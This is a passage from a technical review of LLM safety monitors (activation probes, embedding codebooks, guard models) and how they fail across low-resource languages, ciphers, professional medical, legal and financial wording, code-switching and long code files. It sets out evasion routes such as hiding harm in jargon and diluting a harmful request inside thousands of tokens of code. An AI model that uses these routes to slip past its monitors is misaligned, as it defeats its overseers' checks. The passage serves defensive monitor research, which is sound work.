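A more flexible classifier did better. Aziz and colleagues computed one direction for each high-resource language, found the ten axes that best capture these directions, and trained a logistic regression on prompts' positions along those axes. With 32 Amharic examples per class added, the classifier flagged 83.6% of harmful Amharic prompts in Qwen, which had refused 4.4% of them. They also used the classifier to decide when to strengthen or remove the harmfulness direction as the model answered, which raised the average refusal rate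 for harmful low-resource prompts from 43.9% to 67.2%.

They also checked whether examples from one low-resource language help with the others. These are the average F1 scores:

| Model | Tested on the same language | Tested on the other five |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 0.912 | 0.908 |
| Qwen | 0.843 | 0.792 |
| Llama | 0.804 | 0.628 |

The language of the examples hardly matters for Gemma, but it does for Llama. With examples from the wrong language, the Llama classifier has an F1 of 0.628, which is lower than the 0.70 it would get by flagging all 572 harmful and 500 harmless prompts. Examples from the right language raise its F1 to 0.804, so the sign of harm is present in Llama too.

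Nearly all these prompts are machine translations, but Aziz and colleagues also tested the classifiers on IndoSafety, which includes harmful prompts that native speakers wrote or edited in Indonesian and three regional languages. After calibration with one example per class, the best classifier for each model had a balanced accuracy (the average of the share of harmful prompts flagged and the share of harmless prompts left unflagged) of 0.902 for Gemma, 0.893 for Qwen and 0.713 for Llama. The result for Gemma and Qwen doesn't depend on translated attacks, although the harmless prompts still came from PolyRefuse.

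### OMNIGUARD and the choice of layer

Another way to cope with languages is to look for a layer where they matter less. Verma, Hines and colleagues (2025), in *OMNIGUARD*, did this with Llama 3.3 70B. They gave the model English sentences e₁, e₂ and so on, together with their translations l₁, l₂ and so on, averaged the activations over each sentence's tokens, and computed a U-Score (universality score) for each layer:

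U-Score = average of sim(eᵢ, lᵢ) − average of sim(eᵢ, lⱼ) for i ≠ j

The first average is the similarity between a sentence and its translation, and the second is the similarity between unrelated sentences. The second can be high in some layers just because all activations point in much the same direction. Subtracting it from the first gives a high score only to layers where translations are closer together than unrelated sentences.

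The score was highest at layer 57 of 81. Verma and colleagues trained a small neural network on activations from that layer, using 2,800 English prompts that they had translated into other languages. Its accuracy averaged 73.4% across four toxicity tests, compared with 68.3% for layer 75, 64.4% for layer 10 and 59.1% for the last layer.

Across all of Verma and colleagues' tests, accuracy averaged 86.2% in 53 natural languages and 73.1% in 20 ciphers, such as text with every letter moved three places along the alphabet. Training covered 37 of these 73 languages and ciphers. On the other 36, which include Amharic, Zulu and Lao, accuracy was 81.9%. PolyGuard, a multilingual guard model that they fine-tuned on the same 37, reached 75.1%.

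These figures seem to support a sign of harm that carries over between languages, but they measure recall more than the separation of harmful from harmless text. The unseen-language average covers seven benchmarks, and five of them appear to contain only harmful prompts, because a guard model that flagged almost nothing scored near 0% accuracy on those five and near 50% on the other two. Across all 73 languages and ciphers, OMNIGUARD's accuracy was 87% to 90% on the five harmful-only sets, but 77% and 75% on the two that also contain harmless text. If its recall was about 88% on all seven, it must have flagged over a third of the harmless texts in the last two.

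Verma and colleagues also asked the same Llama model to judge whether sentences in each language were positive or negative. OMNIGUARD was generally more accurate in languages where the model judged sentiment well, as expected if a monitor can detect only what its underlying model understands. But its accuracy was sometimes fairly high even where the model's sentiment judgements were close to chance. A few recognisable words may be enough to detect harm in these languages. A classifier that tends to flag unfamiliar text would also score well on tests that contain only harmful text.

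### Harmless prompts that sound harmful

The AUCs in the 23-language study depend on which harmless prompts the harmful ones are compared with. In PolyRefuse, the harmful prompts come from three collections of attacks, and the harmless ones come from Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions. A classifier could partly separate them by topic, phrasing or length. Balani and Panda (2026) found in *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide* that length alone separates prompts in one of those attack collections from Alpaca prompts with an AUC of 0.688.

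Balani and Panda repeated the test with harmless prompts that are harder to tell apart from harmful ones. They used XSTest, which has 250 harmless prompts that sound dangerous, such as one on how to kill a Python process (a running computer program), and 200 harmful prompts that resemble them. On these, length alone gives an AUC of 0.534. They trained a logistic regression on English activations only and applied it to translations in nine languages. Here are the AUCs for six of the ten languages, with Aya Expanse, a multilingual model, as a second test:

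| Language | Qwen, easy harmless prompts | Qwen, hard harmless prompts | Aya Expanse, hard harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.000 | 0.997 | 0.998 |
| French | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.995 |
| Hindi | 1.000 | 0.931 | 0.980 |
| Telugu | 0.998 | 0.791 | 0.804 |
| Swahili | 0.991 | 0.786 | 0.767 |
| Amharic | 0.977 | 0.561 | 0.547 |

Balani and Panda get a result similar to that of Aziz and colleagues when the harmless prompts are easy. When they are hard, the English-trained classifier performs close to chance in Amharic and is much weaker in Telugu and Swahili. The scores of harmful and harmless prompts are less separated, so a new threshold can't undo the loss. If the Swahili scores follow bell curves of equal width, recall at a 1% false positive rate would drop from about 85% with easy harmless prompts to about 11% with hard ones, even with a threshold chosen for Swahili.

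Bad translation could also explain the drop in AUC. To check this, Balani and Panda translated the prompts back into English and measured how many short letter sequences the results shared with the originals. Telugu, Arabic and Vietnamese scored almost the same, yet the AUC fell by 0.208 in Telugu, 0.039 in Arabic and 0.019 in Vietnamese.

Back-translation misses what would be the most damaging translation error here. Many XSTest prompts are harmless because a word has a second meaning. If a translator renders "kill" with the Telugu verb for killing a person, it translates back to "kill" and the prompt appears correct. But the Telugu version may have lost the meaning that made the original harmless, and only a Telugu speaker could rule this out.

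AUC also tended to fall more in languages that need more tokens per English word, but the pattern was not consistent. On Qwen, Hindi needs slightly more tokens per word than Amharic, but its AUC drops far less. Nine languages are too few to separate the effect of the tokenizer from that of scarce training data.

The problem also occurs outside low-resource languages. Balani and Panda describe an experiment by Dominik Schwarz that didn't vary the language. They report that the AUC of a direction built from averages fell from at least 0.996 to between 0.59 and 0.69 when the harmless prompts were matched to harmful ones in topic and wording. Balani and Panda's own classifier had the advantage of training on English XSTest prompts. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reports that its probes flagged between 29% and 42% of harmless prompts that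 only sounded harmful.

### Four African languages

The strongest evidence that the sign of harm is missing comes from a study of Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. In *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026) translated a set of harmful questions into these languages. Native speakers corrected the translations and also rewrote the questions to fit local usage.

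Oppong and colleagues subtracted the average activations for harmless English prompts from the average for harmful ones and called the result, r_en, the English refusal direction. They computed the same difference within each African language, r_L, and asked how much of the English difference it contains:

retained share = (r_L · r_en) / (r_en · r_en) × 100%

At 100%, harmful and harmless prompts in language L are as far apart along the English direction as they are in English. At 0%, their average scores are equal, and below 0% the harmful prompts score lower on average. These are the results at layer 16 for the corrected translations:

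| Language | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twi | 3.7% | 5.8% | 8.6% |
| Hausa | −0.6% | −1.6% | 1.0% |
| Amharic | 2.1% | −7.4% | −1.2% |
| Swahili | −7.4% | 27.3% | −1.1% |

Of the twelve values, all but Swahili in Llama are below 10%, and six are negative. The locally adapted questions gave similar results, so cultural wording isn't the main cause.

A low retained share can arise in two ways, because it is a product:

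retained share = (|r_L| / |r_en|) × cos(r_L, r_en) × 100%

The first factor compares the sizes of the two differences, and the second depends on the angle between them. The two factors can be separated using the published cosines. For Swahili in Llama, 27.3% is the product of a relative size of 0.59 and a cosine of 0.46. For Hausa in the same model, the relative size is nearly the same, 0.57, but the cosine is −0.03. The activations for harmful and harmless Hausa prompts therefore differ, but in a direction almost unrelated to the English one. Across all twelve cases, the relative size ranges from 0.28 to 0.60.

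A third possibility is that the sign of harm is present in a language but lies along a different direction in the embedding space than it does in English. A monitor that uses the English direction would miss it at any threshold, but a classifier trained on examples in that language could find it.

### Do the studies contradict each other?

In Qwen, the retained share for Swahili and Amharic is just below zero, meaning that harmful prompts score no higher on average than harmless ones. This would normally give an AUC of about 0.5, but Aziz and colleagues found AUCs far above that for both languages in the same model.

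Both teams subtracted the harmless average from the harmful one at the last token, so they calculated the same quantity under two names. Aziz and colleagues even chose their layers by the effect on refusal. A model can represent harm without refusing, but that distinction doesn't explain the teams' conflicting results.

The choice of layer explains little in Qwen's case either, because one team used layer 15 and the other layer 16. It may matter more in Llama, where the layers were 10 and 16. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (Ivanova, 2026) reports that in a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, the direction for Bashkir, a Turkic language spoken in Russia, had a cosine of about −0.01 with the English direction at layer 30. The two aligned best between layers 35 and 40. For Tajik, the best match with English came earlier, around layers 20 to 25. Measuring at a single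 fixed layer can therefore make two directions look unrelated even if they align at other layers.

Aziz and colleagues pooled ten languages, whereas Oppong and colleagues used only English. Pooling probably helps, since a direction computed from ten languages should depend less on the peculiarities of any one. But it can't be the whole explanation, because Balani and Panda also trained only on English and still reached 0.991 in Swahili and 0.977 in Amharic with easy harmless prompts, although they used logistic regression, which is more flexible than subtracting averages.

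The choice of harmless prompts is the most likely cause. Each difference between averages contains a part due to harm, g, and a part due to the different sources of the harmful and harmless prompts, d:

r_en = g_en + d_en

r_L = g_L + d_L

PolyRefuse uses translations of the same prompts in every language, so d is much the same everywhere. Even if g_L were zero, the directions would agree to some extent and the AUC would stay above 0.5, so this design overstates how well the sign of harm carries over. Oppong and colleagues took their harmless English prompts from one collection, the Twi prompts from a set of parallel English and Twi sentences, and the rest from versions of Aya, a multilingual collection of instructions. Their d therefore differs between English and each African language, which can push the retained share down, even below zero, when harm looks the same in both. Their design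 probably understates how well the sign carries over.

Ivanova used the PolyRefuse prompts for every language, so differences in prompt source can't explain why the Bashkir direction was unrelated to the English one at the usual layer. The silhouette score, which runs from −1 to 1 and is high when prompts lie much closer to their own group than to the other, was 0.356 for English, 0.169 for Belarusian, 0.085 for Yoruba, 0.065 for Tajik and 0.046 for Bashkir. Harmful and harmless prompts were therefore less separated in these four languages than in English. The model answered 4.9% of harmful prompts in English, 24.7% in Belarusian and 87.9% in Bashkir.

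A low silhouette score computed over all the dimensions of an activation is weaker evidence that the sign of harm is missing than it seems. Suppose an activation has 100 independent dimensions with equal spread, and harmful and harmless prompts differ along only one of them, enough to give an AUC of 0.99. Two prompts from the same group are then about 14.1 standard deviations apart, and two from different groups about 14.5, so the silhouette score is only 0.03. A monitor that uses only the dimension where the groups differ would still separate them almost perfectly.

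Ifebi and colleagues' matched pairs of harmful and harmless prompts provide the best available test of whether the sign exists at all. Their probes, trained separately for each language, worked well in Swahili but were close to chance in the later layers in Yoruba and Zulu. Together with Balani and Panda's 0.79 for an English-trained classifier, this suggests that Swahili activations contain information about harm and that an English direction recovers part of that information. The case that the sign is missing, or at least very faint, is much stronger for Yoruba and Amharic than for Swahili.

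### How a prompt's language gets into its harm score

If a language adds the same offset o to every activation, every score changes by o · v. Scores therefore shift only when the offset lies partly along the harm direction v. In the two-number example, where v is (0.6, 0.8), an offset of (−2, −1) lowers every score by 2.0, while an offset of (4, −3) changes no score because it is at right angles to v.

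Upadhyaya and Sikdar (2026), in *When Safety Speaks a Language*, measured how much the signals for harm and language overlap in the three models that Aziz and colleagues used. They broke the activations down into thousands of simpler components, each with its own direction. In every layer, they picked the five components that best predicted a harmful answer and the five that best identified the prompt's language, then compared the directions of the two groups by cosine similarity. In the last third of the layers, the average similarity was 0.30 for Llama and 0.34 for Qwen. For Gemma, it was between 0.08 and 0.13, depending on the language.

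Gemma's low overlap fits its good results in the 23-language study, where examples from one low-resource language worked almost equally well for the others. Overlap doesn't explain why Llama did worse than Qwen, since Qwen's overlap is slightly higher. The choice of layer might explain it, because Upadhyaya and Sikdar found that languages share almost no safety components in the first third of the layers. Llama's direction came from layer 10, the last one in that third, while Qwen's and Gemma's came from the middle third, where languages share more.

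The move to a later layer, rather than the harder prompts, may also account for some of the collapse in AUC that Balani and Panda observed. In each test they used the layer that worked best for English, which was layer 13 of Qwen for easy harmless prompts and layer 23 for hard ones. Layer 23 lies in the last third of the layers, where harm and language overlap most.

Of the eight languages that Upadhyaya and Sikdar studied, English shared the fewest late-layer safety components with the others. That is a reason to build a harmfulness direction from several languages, even when English has the most labelled data. But none of the eight is among the six languages in Aziz and colleagues' low-resource tier, and the components predict whether the model's answer is harmful rather than whether the prompt is.

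Prompts that switch between languages are a harder case, because a single offset doesn't describe them and an operator can't pick a threshold by language. In *Latent Safety Probes* (2026), probes for four model families had AUCs between 0.355 and 0.557 on such prompts, even after retraining on several languages. The retraining improved 19 of the 40 combinations of model family and language and made 21 worse. But the labels came from Llama Guard 3, which missed more than half of the toxic prompts in RTP-LX in tests by Bai and colleagues and by Verma and colleagues. Some of the probes' apparent errors may therefore be labeling errors.

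## Do monitors over-flag or miss harm in medical, legal and financial text?

A pharmacist asks, "What dose of paracetamol is toxic for a small child?" The question is harmless but shares a topic with requests for help with poisoning, so it probably lies close to some entry in a codebook. An analyst writes, "List methods to obscure high haircuts in asset evaluations." In finance, a haircut is a reduction in an asset's value to allow for risk, and hiding one can mislead investors. The prompt contains no alarming words, so a general-purpose filter may let it through, as Choi, Kim and colleagues point out in *ExpGuard* (2026).

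This example uses invented scores to show why over-flagging and missed harm are hard to fix together. As before, the similarity to the nearest codebook entry is roughly a topic part plus an intent part.

| Prompt | Nearest entry | Topic part | Intent part | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic dose (harmless) | Poisoning a relative | 0.68 | 0.05 | 0.73 |
| Haircuts (harmful) | Faking company accounts | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.60 |

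A threshold of 0.70 flags the pharmacist and misses the analyst. No other threshold gets both right, so this is a loss of separation.

### What the tests of embedding-based monitors cover

A literature search found no test that scores an embedding-based monitor separately on medical, legal and financial text. The claim that these monitors both flag harmless text and miss harm in these fields is therefore an inference from related evidence, some of which counts against it.

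Ahmed and colleagues report a 5.4% false positive rate on 15,000 harmless prompts, which include questions about medicine, law and historical violence. They give one rate for the whole set, so the average could hide a high rate among the medical questions.

*Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) tested a monitor that follows a prompt's activations from layer to layer. Depending on the language model, it wrongly flagged 0.3% to 0.6% of MMLU, a set of exam questions in many subjects, including medicine and law. Even if all those false alarms fell on one tenth of the questions, the rate in that tenth would be 3% to 6%. The monitor flagged about 3% to 6% of the everyday instructions in Alpaca. The low MMLU rate may not hold for professionals' requests, because an exam question usually describes a case and asks for the right answer, while a working pharmacist or lawyer often asks how to do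 something.

Monitors can flag far more harmless requests when those requests closely resemble harmful ones. Schwarz (2026), in *The Entanglement Wall*, found that probes with thresholds set on general text flagged 69% to 99% of harmless requests on the same topics as harmful ones, but at most 1.2% of XSTest's harmless prompts. In *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026), a probe with a threshold set on alarming-sounding harmless prompts flagged 59% of harmless prompts written in the style of jailbreaks. Neither result is split by profession, but both show that a low false positive rate on one kind of harmless text doesn't guarantee a low rate on another.

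### Embeddings of financial text

Embedding benchmarks can show whether encoders preserve the distinctions that matter in a field. *FinMTEB* (Tang and Yang, 2025) includes 64 financial datasets in English and Chinese, covering sources such as news, annual reports and customer complaints. Tang and Yang tested 15 models on the 35 English datasets.

The similarity task compares each model's cosine similarities with human ratings of pairs of texts from company reports. The table gives the rank correlation for that task and scores on other measures for search and classification. Higher is better for all three.

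| Model | Similarity | Search | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word counts | 0.485 | 0.208 | 0.470 |
| Echo | 0.438 | 0.644 | 0.653 |
| Fin-E5 | 0.434 | 0.711 | 0.757 |
| voyage-3-large | 0.415 | 0.746 | 0.686 |
| e5-mistral-7b-instruct | 0.380 | 0.675 | 0.645 |
| bge-large-en-v1.5 | 0.340 | 0.646 | 0.644 |

Counting words agrees with the human ratings better than any of the embedding models do. Tang and Yang attribute this to the standard phrases that fill annual reports, along with specialised terms. Two passages can differ only in the few words that matter to an investor. A codebook that relies on cosine similarity would have the same difficulty telling a harmful prompt from a harmless one when both use the same professional boilerplate.

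This finding is narrow because the English similarity task has only two datasets, both from company reports. Word counts do far worse than the embedding models at search, so they would be a poor replacement for embeddings in a monitor.

They also conclude that scores on general benchmarks predict financial performance poorly, but the evidence for this is weaker than they suggest. An earlier version of the work, *Do We Need Domain-Specific Embedding Models?* (Tang and Yang, 2024), lists both scores for seven general-purpose models. The rank correlation between the two sets of scores is 0.75. With only seven models, that figure is very uncertain, but it doesn't support their statement that the scores are uncorrelated. The two weakest models on the general benchmark are also the two weakest on finance. The order changes mainly near the top, where e5-mistral-7b-instruct moves from third on the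 general benchmark to first on finance.

All seven models scored lower on finance, by 0.9 to 8.6 points and by 4.4 on average. The two benchmarks contain different datasets, so the financial one may be harder. To test this, Tang and Yang compared texts of similar difficulty, using four measures that included readability and how often ChatGPT answered wrongly, and still found lower scores on financial text. But their statistical analysis attributes nearly all the variation in average scores to the domain and almost none to the model. This is hard to reconcile with their own results, in which the best and worst models on finance are 10.4 points apart.

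Training on financial text helps with some tasks. Tang and Yang made Fin-E5 by training e5-mistral-7b-instruct further on synthetic financial questions and documents. This raised the model's classification score by 11 points, but its average over all seven tasks rose by only 3 points, to 0.677. The voyage-3-large model matches that average, though it is not a finance model.

Financial text also varies. Tang and Yang took up to 1,000 texts from each dataset, averaged their embeddings and compared the averages. The mean cosine similarity between datasets was 0.4, and most pairs were below 0.6. A monitor's scores for harmless customer complaints may therefore differ a good deal from its scores for harmless annual reports, and a threshold set on one may not suit the other.

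### Harm hidden in professional terms

Researchers have tested guard models more directly in specialist fields. Choi and colleagues built a test set of 2,275 items in finance, medicine and law. They collected 2,646 technical terms from Wikipedia and had GPT-4o write harmful prompts around them. They derived the harmless prompts from Wikipedia articles. Three language models then labelled the items.

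The table compares F1 scores on these prompts with each guard's average on six public safety tests.

| Guard | Public tests | Finance | Medicine | Law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 84.2 | 84.8 | 81.0 | 88.0 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 78.9 | 74.3 | 69.1 | 67.5 |
| Aegis Guard Defensive | 75.5 | 84.8 | 77.7 | 85.7 |
| Llama Guard 1 | 69.7 | 66.3 | 41.2 | 65.9 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 68.4 | 2.4 | 38.5 | 11.8 |
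| OpenAI Moderation | 36.7 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.7 |

ShieldGemma's F1 score falls from a respectable level on the public tests to almost zero in finance, and OpenAI's moderation service catches essentially none of the harmful financial prompts. WildGuard scores about the same in finance as on the public tests, and Aegis Guard scores higher. F1 depends on the share of harmful prompts in a test, so small differences between columns mean little, but ShieldGemma's drop is too large to explain that way.

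Llama Guard 3 and the Aegis guards flagged more of the specialist prompts after Choi and colleagues disguised them with certain jailbreak methods. The researchers suggest that these guards detected the disguise but had failed to detect the harm in the original wording.

### Nineteen guards in law, finance and social media

*POLY-GUARD* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) is a larger comparison of 19 guards on more than 100,000 items in eight domains: social media, human resources, finance, law, education, code generation, cybersecurity and general regulation. It does not cover medicine. It is unrelated to PolyGuard, the multilingual guard model in the previous section.

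Kang and colleagues extracted over 1,000 rules from more than 150 policy documents. The legal policies come from bodies such as the American Bar Association and state bars, and their rules cover matters like forged documents and fabricated evidence. For each rule, a language model with few safety restrictions wrote a text that breaks it and then a second version on the same subject that complies, so the harmless texts are deliberately difficult to classify.

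The main results give recall and F1 but no false positive rates. Those can be recovered, because harmful and harmless texts are equally common in the benchmark. If r is recall and f is the false positive rate, then

F1 = 2r / (1 + r + f)

f = 2r/F1 − 1 − r

The appendix gives false positive rates (FPR) for law, and the formula reproduces them to within about two percentage points for the guards in the table below. The FPRs for social media and finance are calculated with the formula. The social media figures are averages over three kinds of platform.

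| Guard | Social media recall | Social media FPR | Finance recall | Finance FPR | Law recall | Law FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 2 | 43% | 11% | 83% | 74% | 87% | 92% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 58% | 22% | 61% | 47% | 66% | 67% |
| WildGuard | 87% | 44% | 77% | 1% | 64% | 2% |
| Granite Guardian 3B | 84% | 51% | 86% | 4% | 74% | 11% |
| Aegis Defensive | 73% | 25% | 61% | 1% | 36% | 1% |

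On legal text, Llama Guard 2 has the highest recall of these guards because it flags nearly everything, including a slightly higher share of the harmless texts than of the harmful ones. Changing its threshold wouldn't help, because its scores no longer separate the two.

WildGuard and Aegis Defensive change in the opposite way. They flag both harmful and harmless text less often in law than in social media, as if their scores had shifted down. WildGuard even separates harmful from harmless text better in law. If its verdicts came from scores that follow bell curves of equal width, the average scores of the two groups would be about 1.3 standard deviations apart in social media and 2.4 in law. A lower threshold for legal text could then catch much of the missed harm with a modest increase in false alarms. This calculation is untested because the guards in this comparison returned only verdicts,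 without scores.

The appendix divides law into seven subsets by source. In the one based on the Texas Bar, Llama Guard 2 flags every harmless item and ten of the 19 guards flag none. Five of those ten also catch none of the harmful items, so their zero false positive rate doesn't show that they can tell harmful text from harmless text. WildGuard, one of the other five, catches 78%. The subset appears to have only about 40 harmless items, because the published rates move in steps of 0.025. With that few items, a guard with a true false positive rate of 7% would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none of them.

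A guard's accuracy depends on the form of the text as well as its field. Kang and colleagues also tested the guards on conversations built from the legal requests. In the American Bar Association subset, Granite Guardian 3B caught 70% of harmful requests but only 3% of harmful conversations. Aegis Defensive caught 32% of harmful requests and 67% of harmful conversations, but its false positive rate rose from 1% to 54%. An operator who calibrates a monitor on single legal questions can't assume that it will perform the same way on whole conversations.

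### High-risk medical questions

Li, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails*, tested four guards on 1,100 harmful medical questions and 1,000 harmless ones from US medical licensing exams. The harmful questions cover topics such as poisoning, overdose and dangerous drug interactions, and about 40% of them have a professional or forensic framing.

Some of the paper's figures contradict each other. Where its percentages don't match its own counts or its appendix, the table gives both values.

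| Guard | Harmful questions flagged | Harmless questions flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 98.6% | 7.4% or 6.4% |
| Granite Guardian 3.2 3B | 97.5% or 96.6% | 3.8% |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 98.5% or 94.9% | 5.3% or 1.3% |
| OpenAI omni-moderation | 46.0% | 0.2% or 0.1% |

On either set of figures, the three open guards catch nearly all the harm and OpenAI's service misses more than half. This seems to contradict Choi and colleagues, who found that ShieldGemma and OpenAI's service did very badly on medical prompts. However, the two studies tested different versions and different kinds of harm. Li and colleagues ask about poisoning, sexual assault and chemical weapons, which general safety training also covers. Choi and colleagues' examples include a question about giving intravenous nutrition by an unsuitable route, a danger that can only be recognised with medical knowledge. Knowing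 that a prompt is medical is therefore not enough to predict whether a guard will miss the harm.

If one question in 1,000 on a hospital's system were harmful, only about one in 76 of Llama Guard's flags would be correct at the higher of its two false positive rates. Exam questions may understate the problem. Li and colleagues print wrongly blocked questions that are closer to clinical work, such as one about drugs for severe breathlessness in palliative care, but they don't report a false positive rate for a full set of such questions.

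Blocking has another drawback in medicine, where a person who asks about an overdose may need to hear where to get help. Without a guard, Llama 3.1 8B gave unsafe answers to 1.6% of the harmful questions and usually directed users towards safe care. It scored 96.2 on the paper's 100-point scale for safe, useful answers. With Llama Guard 3 1B in front of it, the unsafe rate fell to 0.1%, but the score fell to 1.3 because nearly every user got a standard refusal. Giving flagged questions a slower check or a specially written reply would avoid some of this loss.

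### From guard models to similarity scores

A codebook is more likely to share the guards' misses than their false alarms. A guard with seven billion parameters was trained on a great deal of financial text. If it misses the harm in a prompt about haircuts, a much smaller encoder probably won't place that prompt near a plainly worded request to deceive investors. However, the operator can add the specialist prompt to the codebook, and close variants will then score high even if the encoder represents the harm poorly.

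False alarms depend more on the particular system. Llama Guard 2 flags 92% of harmless legal texts and Aegis Defensive flags 1% of the same texts, so the errors can't come from legal language alone. A codebook tends to over-flag harmless text only on topics that its entries cover. If it has no entries about fabricated evidence, it will probably flag neither requests to fabricate evidence nor a lawyer's questions about the subject. Adding such entries after a missed attack can cause a monitor that missed harm in a field to over-flag harmless text in that field.

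When a monitor uses a classifier trained on embeddings or activations, the training method also affects whether over-flagging or missed harm is the more common error. Schwarz's simplest probes flagged most of the harmless same-topic requests. Other classifiers trained on the same activations flagged at most 21% of those requests, but they caught only 20% to 67% of the harmful ones.

### Unfamiliar wording or different rules?

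A monitor can fail in a specialist field because the text is unfamiliar or because the field has different rules about what counts as harmful. The first problem is a domain shift, and better embeddings or calibration may reduce it. In the second case, the monitor may represent the text accurately, but its output may still differ from the label.

Choi and colleagues give examples of both. The haircut prompt breaks an ordinary rule against deception and is difficult because of its vocabulary. Another prompt is a request for ways to question potential jurors so as to exclude those with diverse viewpoints. Lawyers routinely try to select favourable jurors, so whether this request is harmful depends on which methods legal ethics allows. A third is about arbitrage betting, which means placing bets with several bookmakers to guarantee a profit. Choi and colleagues label this prompt harmful but note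 that the practice isn't always illegal, though many betting platforms forbid it.

Labels like these need expert review, but only the financial ones had it. Several team members with banking experience checked them and agreed closely with the language models' labels (a kappa of 0.89 for prompts, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). Choi and colleagues take this as support for the medical and legal labels too, but it is weak evidence of whether a lawyer would agree with the models' labels on a topic like jury selection.

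Aegis Defensive's results suggest that a monitor's score depends heavily on the rules used to define harm. Its F1 score on legal prompts is 85.7 in Choi and colleagues' test and 52.1 in Kang and colleagues'. Both tests use legal language, but the first applies 13 general categories of harm, such as fraud and privacy violations, while the second applies rules from legal bodies. The tests also differ in how models wrote the texts, so the rules may not explain the whole gap.

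Training on specialist examples doesn't separate the two causes either. Choi and colleagues' guard had an F1 of 93.3 on their test, and 85.3 when they trained it without the specialist data. Those examples teach a guard both a field's vocabulary and the labellers' view of what is harmful there, and the test items come from the same process as the training data.

A cleaner experiment would vary wording and rules independently. It would use one request that is harmful under an ordinary rule and one that breaks only a professional rule, and write each in both plain language and professional terms, with matched harmless versions of all four. The drop in recall from plain to professional wording under the same rule would measure domain shift, and the drop from the ordinary to the professional rule in the same style of wording would measure the effect of the rules. None of the three guard benchmarks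 has this design.

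## What changes when the input is source code or security work?

A script that lists the open ports on a network is the same text whether the owner's security team runs it or an intruder does. Code usually doesn't show why someone wants to run it. If a monitor has only the script, no threshold can separate the two users, so any evidence of intent has to come from the surrounding conversation. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) print a test conversation in which a user presents destroying a company's billing records as routine offboarding work. Their monitor, a probe on the activations of a model from their company, Reflection AI, flagged the request, but Kimi K3, a language model they used as a text monitor, did not.

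Code is also unusual text for an encoder trained mostly on prose. Files in the same programming language repeat the same keywords, brackets and indentation, so two unrelated Python files share many tokens and probably get a higher similarity score than their purposes warrant, as two unrelated Chinese sentences do. Most of the ordinary-language meaning is in the names of variables and functions. Programmers choose these freely, so whether two programs share names doesn't reliably show whether they do the same thing.

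### Similar words or similar purpose?

Benchmarks of code embeddings mostly test search, in which an encoder finds the code that fits a description. Encoders trained on code beat keyword search by wide margins on these tests, according to *Embeddings vs. Grep* (2026). But the tests mostly use tidy queries and old code, some of which the encoders may have seen in training.

*Embeddings vs. Grep* compares thirteen encoders with BM25 on files from real software projects. BM25 is a standard keyword search that counts shared words and gives more weight to rare ones. When the queries also contained words from the code, BM25 matched or beat the encoders on every set of Python files. Much of an encoder's advantage in code search therefore seems to come from linking everyday words to the names programmers use. A codebook of plain English requests needs that link too, but the link doesn't show that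 the embedding captures what the code does.

Encoders trained on code aren't always better than general text encoders. *CelloAI* (2025), which describes a coding assistant for physicists, tested two of each. On prompts that were mostly text, the general encoders matched or beat the code encoders. The four ranged from 23 million to 2.6 billion parameters, and newer and larger ones usually scored higher, so the test can't isolate the effect of training on code. It still suggests that an operator whose users mix English with code should test both kinds.

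Neither comparison tests whether an encoder can tell harmful code from harmless code. Both also rank files for one query at a time, so they can't show whether scores shift between code and prose, a limit they share with translation matching.

### A short request in a long file

Many monitors average over tokens, and a source file can have thousands of them. A mean-pooled linear probe gives each token j a score, the product of its activations x_j with the probe's weights w, and takes the mean over all n tokens:

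score = (1/n) × (w · x_1 + w · x_2 + … + w · x_n)

Suppose that a harmful request has 30 tokens with an average score of 4, and that the user pastes it into 2,970 tokens of ordinary code with an average of −2. With a threshold of 0, the monitor would flag the request on its own. Together with the code, the score is

(30 × 4 + 2,970 × (−2)) / 3,000 = −1.94

The code alone scores −2.00. Lowering the threshold to −1.95 would not help, because ordinary files differ from one another by far more than 0.06. This loss of separation occurs even though the probe scores every token correctly. A codebook with averaged embeddings has the same weakness, since the surrounding code moves the embedding away from the matching entry.

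Kramár and colleagues measured the effect while developing their probes for Gemini. They inserted harmful cybersecurity requests into prompts of up to about a million tokens, filled with public code. The probes in the table differ mainly in how they combine the token scores, and only the last one was trained on long prompts.

| How the probe combines tokens | Short attacks missed | Attacks in long code missed | Long harmless coding prompts flagged |
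|---|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Weighted mean | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Highest-scoring tokens | 8.4% | 0.0% | 44.0% |
| Highest-scoring window of ten tokens | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Weighted mean, trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |

The plain mean misses 99% of attacks in long code, compared with 14% in short prompts. The long and short prompts contained different requests, but that can't account for such a large increase.

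Using the highest-scoring tokens removes the dilution and creates the opposite problem. If each harmless token has a chance p of crossing the threshold by accident, and the tokens are independent, a prompt of n tokens triggers a false alarm with probability

1 − (1 − p)^n

If each token independently has a one-in-a-million chance of triggering a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 0.01% for a 100-token prompt and 59% for a 900,000-token prompt. Real tokens aren't independent, so the chance rises more slowly, but a threshold that suits short prompts will still be too low for long ones. Averaging scores over a ten-token window smooths out a stray high score without diluting the signal from a harmful request. Training on long prompts worked about as well but cost 22 times as much as training on short ones.

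Averaging is only one reason that long inputs are hard. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small language model that read the prompts as text, missed 11% of the short attacks and 55% of those in long code.

### Harmful requests rewritten as code

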